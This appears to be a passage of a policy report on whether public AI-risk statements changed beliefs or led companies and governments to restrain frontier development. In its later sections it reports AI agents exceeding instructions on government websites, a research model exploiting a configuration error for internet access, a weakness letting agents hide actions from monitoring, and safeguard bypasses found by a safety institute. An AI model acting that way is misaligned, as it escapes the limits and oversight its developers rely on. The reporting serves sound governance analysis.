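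Chinese developers are the hardest to include. American companies could sign without them and agree that the commitment would lapse if a Chinese model reached a stated score on a stated test. Amodei's ceiling would then be a definite condition, and rivals would not have to guess how long the American lead is. A company that offered such a commitment would lose almost nothing if the others refused to sign. If a developer says it wants everyone to slow down but will not make this offer even with legal permission, its rivals have good reason to doubt it.

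## What surveys and message tests show about beliefs

The heads of AI companies may have several reasons to say publicly that they favour a slower pace. People who answer an anonymous survey get no publicity and commit themselves to nothing, so their answers are in some ways better evidence of belief than a signature on a public statement. But an anonymous answer cannot reassure a rival, because nobody knows who gave it.

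### What researchers believe

The usual baseline is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues. One version of its question on extinction asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

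Researchers' median estimate is well below the roughly 13 per cent at which the two-developer example becomes an assurance game, and their mean estimate is just above it. The survey therefore leaves open which game developers would be playing if they thought as researchers do. This is only an illustration, because the question did not specify whether companies would be racing.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was among about 20,000 people invited to take part in the survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential threat for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the research group behind the survey, answers such criticism by pointing out that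 four different wordings gave similar medians, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent. This is a good reply to the objection that the wording of a single question produced the result, but it does not show how the people who declined would have answered.

There is little sign that the typical researcher had become more worried by 2023. Hoes and Gilardi note in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that the median was also 5 per cent in a survey that Grace and others published in 2018, although the earlier question was about AI reaching human-level intelligence. No newer survey of the same kind seems to have replaced the 2023 one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. It is therefore unknown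 whether researchers' estimates have risen since the Bletchley Declaration and the International AI Safety Report.

A smaller survey helps explain why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those invited. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

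The "tool" group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that explaining basic concepts would make warnings more effective. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and a single survey cannot show whether the worry or the knowledge came first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also come through one fellowship programme.

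In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least one in five must have agreed with both. Some signatories of documents like the 2023 statement probably hold both views too, since people can sign because they think a danger deserves attention even if they also think others exaggerate it.

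*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large expert survey, a Delphi study that ran three rounds of the same questions with 272 experts in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. They put the chance at 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

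These numbers are much higher than a median of 5 per cent, but they measure something different. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise. Their study is better evidence of which dangers experts rank highest, and the race itself came near the top.

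### What the public believes

Pollsters and researchers have put the 2023 sentence on extinction to at least three groups of people outside the field. Kestin and Soares give these results:

| Group | Date | People | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

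Only the poll of voters was meant to represent a country. The groups differ too much for the figures to show whether agreement rose or fell after 2023.

Voters also seem more worried than specialists. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. On average, the voters rated the harms as likelier and more damaging, and a larger share of them wanted development to slow down. Both groups thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. The experts may not be typical, since the researchers emailed 8,000 to find these 120.

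People can agree that a danger should be a global priority and still rarely think about it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. In various polls, about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has held steady. Neither the 2023 statement nor the Bletchley summit set off a lasting rise in online searches for "AI extinction".

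American local officials became more worried about AI and more supportive of regulating it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. The share who expected AI's overall effect to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the second was already under way when the statement on extinction came out, so ChatGPT is much more likely than the statement to have caused the change.

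### What people think others believe

To find out whether the 2023 statement created common knowledge of experts' concern, someone would have had to ask people, before and after it came out, what they thought others believed. Such surveys are very rare.

The closest survey was carried out in May and June 2022, a year before the statement. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about 30 claims, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

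Some guesses were badly wrong. Respondents expected 47 per cent of their colleagues to think that existing methods, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. The few who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average, though not by much.

Respondents judged opinion about artificial general intelligence much better. 58 per cent agreed that it should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents had predicted a similar split. Michael and colleagues remarked that thanks to the survey, "we can know that we know that it's controversial". They were describing how publishing the results moved the field from mutual knowledge towards common knowledge.

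In the same survey, which covered one large branch of AI, 36 per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues do not list this among their main examples of misjudged opinion, and researchers knew that they were divided over general intelligence. The survey therefore gives little support to Hendrycks's claim that people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", although researchers may still have underestimated how many colleagues feared extinction in particular.

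No published survey seems to have asked researchers, national officials or frontier developers' staff similar questions since the three documents appeared. Hatz and colleagues asked officials for their own views, not what they thought other officials believed. The Seismic Foundation's poll came a little closer, finding that 42 per cent of the public thought AI developers did not have people's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. But this was a judgement about developers' motives, not about how dangerous developers think AI is. There is therefore only one early, partial measurement of what the 2023 statement was meant to change, and nothing to compare it with.

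### What messages about agreement can change

Experiments on other subjects give some idea of what a public show of expert agreement can do. In a typical one, researchers tell some participants that scientists overwhelmingly agree on a fact, such as human-caused climate change, and compare them with participants who were not told this. Because participants are assigned to the groups at random, researchers can attribute any difference to the message.

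*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis, combined 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations (*g* = 0.55), and their own belief in the fact the scientists agreed on by 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement than about 71 per cent of those who did not. For belief in the fact itself, the figure was only about 55 per cent (no effect would give 50).

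The experiments suggest that second-order beliefs, such as estimates of how many scientists agree, change fairly easily, even when people's own opinions barely do. This may disappoint anyone who hopes to warn the public, but the organisers of the 2023 statement were trying to change second-order beliefs. Changing those beliefs would have been enough in the case of the two worried developers who each thought the other was complacent.

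The comparison has limits. Participants read the message alone, so they learned what scientists thought without learning that anyone else had read it. They also had less reason to be suspicious than a company reading a competitor's statement. A message about climate change can report that nearly all climate scientists agree, whereas AI researchers are deeply divided about extinction risk. A list of signatories shows how many experts agree but not how many were asked, so readers cannot work out what share of the field it represents.

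Support for action is harder to shift than beliefs. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues recruited 10,527 people online. A message about scientific agreement substantially corrected misperceptions of that agreement (0.47 on a scale much like *g*) and slightly strengthened belief in climate change (0.06 to 0.10). It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference to beliefs, worry or support. The messages worked best on people who had not heard them before and on those who distrusted climate scientists.

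Consensus messages may still increase support for action indirectly. According to the "gateway belief model", people who learn that scientists agree become slightly more convinced and worried themselves, which makes them more willing to support action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concluded that highlighting the consensus does increase support for action on climate change. But in the vaccination experiments reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points, with no causal evidence that support for vaccination followed. People who think scientists agree do tend to favour vaccination, perhaps because both views come from trusting scientists.

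Messages about scientific agreement can also make people more favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments testing messages that scientists agree on beneficial uses of AI. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by persuading people that scientists agreed, which made them more hopeful. A developer that wanted to continue building AI could publicise this kind of agreement as easily as a campaigner could publicise agreement about danger.

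### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply to the editorial. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of doomsday make people care less about today's risks. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant either read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or was in a control group that saw none. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

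The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

One result fit the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. But the effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it may well have been chance. In the first experiment, such headlines had raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms.

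This is good evidence against the simplest distraction claim, that frightening people about the future makes them less worried about the present. It is weaker evidence against Richards and colleagues' point about limited attention, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

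### Which warnings move people

When people have to choose between messages about AI risk, they rank extinction last. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine an unprecedented danger, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

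The test measured which messages people preferred, so a message that ranked last can still persuade people. It also could not show whether anyone would actually sign a petition or write to a politician. The result conflicts less with the Zurich experiments than it seems, because people can become somewhat more worried about extinction and still find a warning about their job more compelling.

Longer exposure to the argument may have a larger effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued to about 180 people at a Harvard event that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. Agreement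 with the 2023 sentence rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. This fits the climate results, in which messages had the most effect on people who had not heard them before. It also suggests that further warnings would do little to change AI developers' minds, since they have heard the arguments for years.

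Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterwards. Without a comparison group, they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The survey found a modest rise in concern after an hour of argument among people who were already concerned, but it cannot show how the same hour would affect voters or executives.

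### Why public opinion says little about rivals

A developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its rivals believe. The finding that 70 per cent of voters agree with the 2023 sentence helps only if company heads think like voters, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Company heads chose to build the technology, know far more about it, and have more to gain from carrying on. A survey of researchers is a better guide, since companies hire from the same field, but an executive may not share the median researcher's views. In Field's survey, people who worked in industry were more likely than academics or safety researchers to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

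Public opinion could still lead to restraint in another way. Voters who are worried enough may elect politicians who penalise reckless development, and a large enough penalty would give developers a reason to hold back even if they knew nothing about one another's fears. This depends more on how highly voters rank AI among their concerns than on how many agree with a statement about extinction, and so far voters have ranked AI low.

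Someone could survey rivals directly by repeating the 2022 NLP survey inside the frontier developers. Staff at each company would estimate the danger, say whether they would support holding back if the others did, and guess how staff elsewhere had answered. If the guesses were too low, publishing the results would correct them at every company at once. Individual answers could stay anonymous, as long as the published totals showed each company separately.

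## What AI companies did afterwards

AI companies can watch how their rivals behave, even though they cannot survey their rivals' staff. Most of the restraint they have seen since 2023 consists of added procedures, many of which stem from a promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### The promise made at Seoul

Sixteen companies initially agreed to the voluntary safety commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. By February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page, the number had risen to 20.

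*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main promises. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Bengio welcomed this last promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

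On paper, this commitment goes further than any of the three main documents because it covers stopping development. Signatories also promised to stop even if their rivals carried on.

Each company also chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories agreed to work with governments and others on defining the thresholds before the Paris summit, but governments did not mention thresholds in the Paris statement. A company could therefore know that its rivals had promised to stop at some threshold without knowing what that threshold was.

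In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' frameworks share.

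Anthropic and OpenAI have each acted on a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger defences against misuse. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

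No signatory seems to have abandoned a model because it could not make the model safe enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards were adequate each time or the companies judged their own work leniently.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the eight that had not. No newer count seems to exist, and a newer one would be harder to interpret because California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework since January 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

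Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before making them public. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't disclosed the results. Such tests may make DeepSeek more careful, but they can't reassure American rivals unless the results are shared.

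Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was happy overall to see the update, but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Other critics complained that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covered.

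In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This kind of conditional commitment is fragile because, if every company had such a clause, a single reckless release could give all of them a reason to relax their requirements.

### An audit of the White House commitments

An earlier set of promises has been audited in more detail than the Seoul ones. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. Two of the researchers separately scored each company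 on each item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual company scores they report fit the lower figure.) This is a serious weakness, because a thief who steals a model's weights can use the model even if its developer was careful about releasing it.

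Companies scored highest, an average of 92 per cent, on helping people identify AI-generated sound and images. Companies that made no models for generating sound or images raised the average because they got full marks by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government.

A zero in this audit could mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its security arrangements secret, perhaps for good reason. But Wang and colleagues were generous in giving credit for constructive steps even when a company acted inconsistently elsewhere. All 16 companies scored for reporting what their models can do, and such reporting also helps to sell the models.

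The audit also could not show whether any company behaved differently because it had signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure which companies found it easy to sign.

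At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages. Neither promise limits what a company may build or release. In July, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had come top in a twice-yearly safety ranking, but that the industry was failing to combat "existential" threats. The ranking is relative, so the top company may still have inadequate safeguards.

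### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes gone beyond added procedures and kept a finished model from the public, though not always by choice.

| Model | What happened | Who wanted it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI kept back the full version for about nine months | OpenAI | Possible misuse, such as mass-produced fake news |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations | Anthropic | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
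| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July | US government | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | OpenAI at first gave it only to trusted partners | US government | Time to assess what it could do |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI delayed its release | OpenAI | Its behaviour "didn't quite meet the bar" |

The two government cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if left alone. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

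The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible. But Jain cited a specific technical reason, and the company gave up revenue from a finished product. It lost little time, since it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

None of the stated reasons refers to a public document. Limited release also predates the documents, as GPT-2 shows. A company often benefits from a limited release even if it expects no rival to follow, because it can still charge selected customers and learn from how they use the model.

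### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has come closest to the strongest degree of restraint, slowing or stopping development. On 18 August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its reasons were its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

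OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company made the announcement. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Fortune (2026) described a new rule that staff must immediately pause a training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

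According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connected the pause with OpenAI agents exceeding their instructions on government websites. OpenAI had disclosed that behaviour hours before it announced the pause. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

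Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its most advanced models now train without internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running during the pause, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

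These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so they are better evidence of concern than signing a statement. But together they lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI told no one about the first, two-week pause until it had started, and possibly until it was over, so its rivals could not plan a pause of their own around it. Outsiders also could not check that training had stopped. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups told Reuters they had not verified this.

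OpenAI's willingness to stop alone is consistent with the two-developer example, in which a developer always does better to race if its rival is racing. The example includes only a catastrophe that harms both developers, while a security failure also harms the company responsible, through repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. At a danger of 0.25, holding while the rival races leaves a developer 1.5 worse off than racing. If carrying on would bring private losses of more than 1.5, it does better to stop, even if it doesn't trust its rival at all.

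A shortage of computing power may also have made it easier to pause training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that pauses training can use some of the freed computing power to serve customers. The shortage probably did not cause either pause, because both followed specific security problems.

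Anthropic did not announce a matching pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Axios wrote that both companies were slowing or staging some releases, but that "neither is stopping". In late September 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, though no other report seems to confirm the suspension.

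### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, developed with METR. Anthropic and 15 other companies later promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

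According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited collective action problems, the familiar objection to stopping alone. That objection applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise. Either the company had expected others to follow and they did not, or it now had more to lose by stopping.

METR's policy director called the change further evidence that "society is not prepared" for potential catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without definite thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no moment at which anyone had to act. Barrett and Dannenberg's students faced a similar problem when they did not know the threshold.

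The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for cases where rivals carried on. Anthropic told Axios in August that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. The company may well believe that it will always have adequate safeguards, in which case the two promises would never conflict in practice.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written promises were a poor guide to what they did next. Critics had accused OpenAI of weakening its framework in 2025, but the company stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, yet it came top of the safety ranking that July.

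The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside Amodei. Less than three years later, Anthropic's explanation showed that the company still did not expect its rivals to hold back.

### Spending

If companies had expected a general slowdown, they might have built data centres more slowly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2023, according to their annual reports. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The plans that Fortune listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026.

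Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The filing came less than two months after Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly.

The spending suggests that none of the companies is counting on a long pause, but it does not prove that they are insincere. Some of the money pays for warehouses or ordinary cloud services, and a developer that stopped training new models would still need computers to run its existing ones. A worried company that expects its rivals to race would also keep building.

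Building data centres also makes a pause harder to agree on. Suppose a developer that holds back loses 1 on idle data centres. At a danger of 0.25, it needs to be 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too, compared with 30 per cent if it had not built them. If both developers build data centres, both need this extra trust.

### Other reasons for restraint

Security incidents explain the pauses better than any public document. Each time, OpenAI cited an incident as a reason, paused soon after it, and used the pause to fix the kind of weakness involved. Reuters reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Any of them might complain to a regulator, sue or take its business elsewhere, so OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to act as well as a scientific one.

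Regulation explains more of the added procedures. Once California required large developers to have a safety framework, having one was no longer voluntary. Politicians may also have influenced the pauses, since Condon reported pressure from lawmakers to slow development. But in the same week Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the White House was not pushing OpenAI to stop.

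Competition law may help explain why companies acted separately. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold among the possible forms of cooperation. Felstead warns that the possibility of an antitrust case could deter companies even if they would win. Anthropic had asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what was legal. Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman discussed pausing jointly with rivals. Those rivals would also have had to agree, so legal doubts were not the only obstacle.

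### Whether the public documents made a difference

The best case that the documents influenced companies begins with *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper the British government wrote for the Bletchley summit. It suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development or release if they lacked the right safeguards. Seven months later, the companies that signed commitments at the Seoul summit promised to do almost exactly that. The official texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) present the summit as following on from Bletchley.

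OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework in an update for the Bletchley summit and published the framework that December. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) listed the framework in a report on its progress towards the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon first published their own frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul.

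These three frameworks pass the attribution test because they came after the Seoul commitments, carried out something the companies had promised there, and predated the California law that later required them. They can be credited mainly to the Seoul commitments and only indirectly to the Bletchley Declaration, because governments might have organised a second summit and asked companies for promises even without the declaration.

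Someone could extend this argument to OpenAI's August pause. One of its two reasons was that Astra might reach the Critical level, at which the framework required extra safeguards during development. The framework goes back to the preparations for Bletchley, so the summit could have contributed to a real delay in training. But the July incident is a more likely cause, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The pause therefore fails the test, though the framework may have made it easier for staff to argue for a pause.

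The strongest argument against crediting the documents is that companies were already moving in this direction. In its 2018 charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The company held back GPT-2 a year later. Anthropic published its framework before the Bletchley summit, and according to the British paper, many leading companies had already committed to six of its nine processes in July 2023. On this view, governments collected good practices from the most careful companies and asked the rest to copy them. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not done so by the end of 2025.

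This objection is stronger for the leading companies than for the ones that followed. Anthropic did not need the Seoul summit to write a framework. Meta is a better example of what a summit can add, because its leaders had refused to sign the 2023 statement and it published a framework only when the deadline arrived. No company seems to have cited the 2023 statement as a reason for adding a procedure, withholding a model or pausing.

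A narrower public offer may have had more effect on a rival. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators close access to Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI had also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing a frontier training run.

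OpenAI had given METR and Redwood some access earlier in the year, so it might have invited the evaluators anyway. But Amodei had offered a specific step that his company would take regardless of what its rivals did, and within about two months a rival had begun to match it.

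## What governments did afterwards

METR and the other evaluators can examine OpenAI's models from the inside because OpenAI invited them. Governments could require this access by law, but the safety institutes they founded around the time of the Bletchley summit have also mostly depended on companies inviting them.

### Safety institutes

Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute a week before the summit, and the US government announced its own on the summit's first day. The declaration could not have caused either, though the approaching summit probably hastened both. The declaration more plausibly led to the network that links the institutes. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, and at Seoul ten countries and the European Union agreed to set one up. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada founded institutes in 2024, and the network,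 which does not include China, held its first meeting that November.

The institutes test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether users can get round its safeguards. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute had tested more than 30 models and found a way past the safeguards of every one. This took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, so some developers were improving their safeguards.

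Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its institute was "not a regulator". Companies decide which models to share and when. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release.

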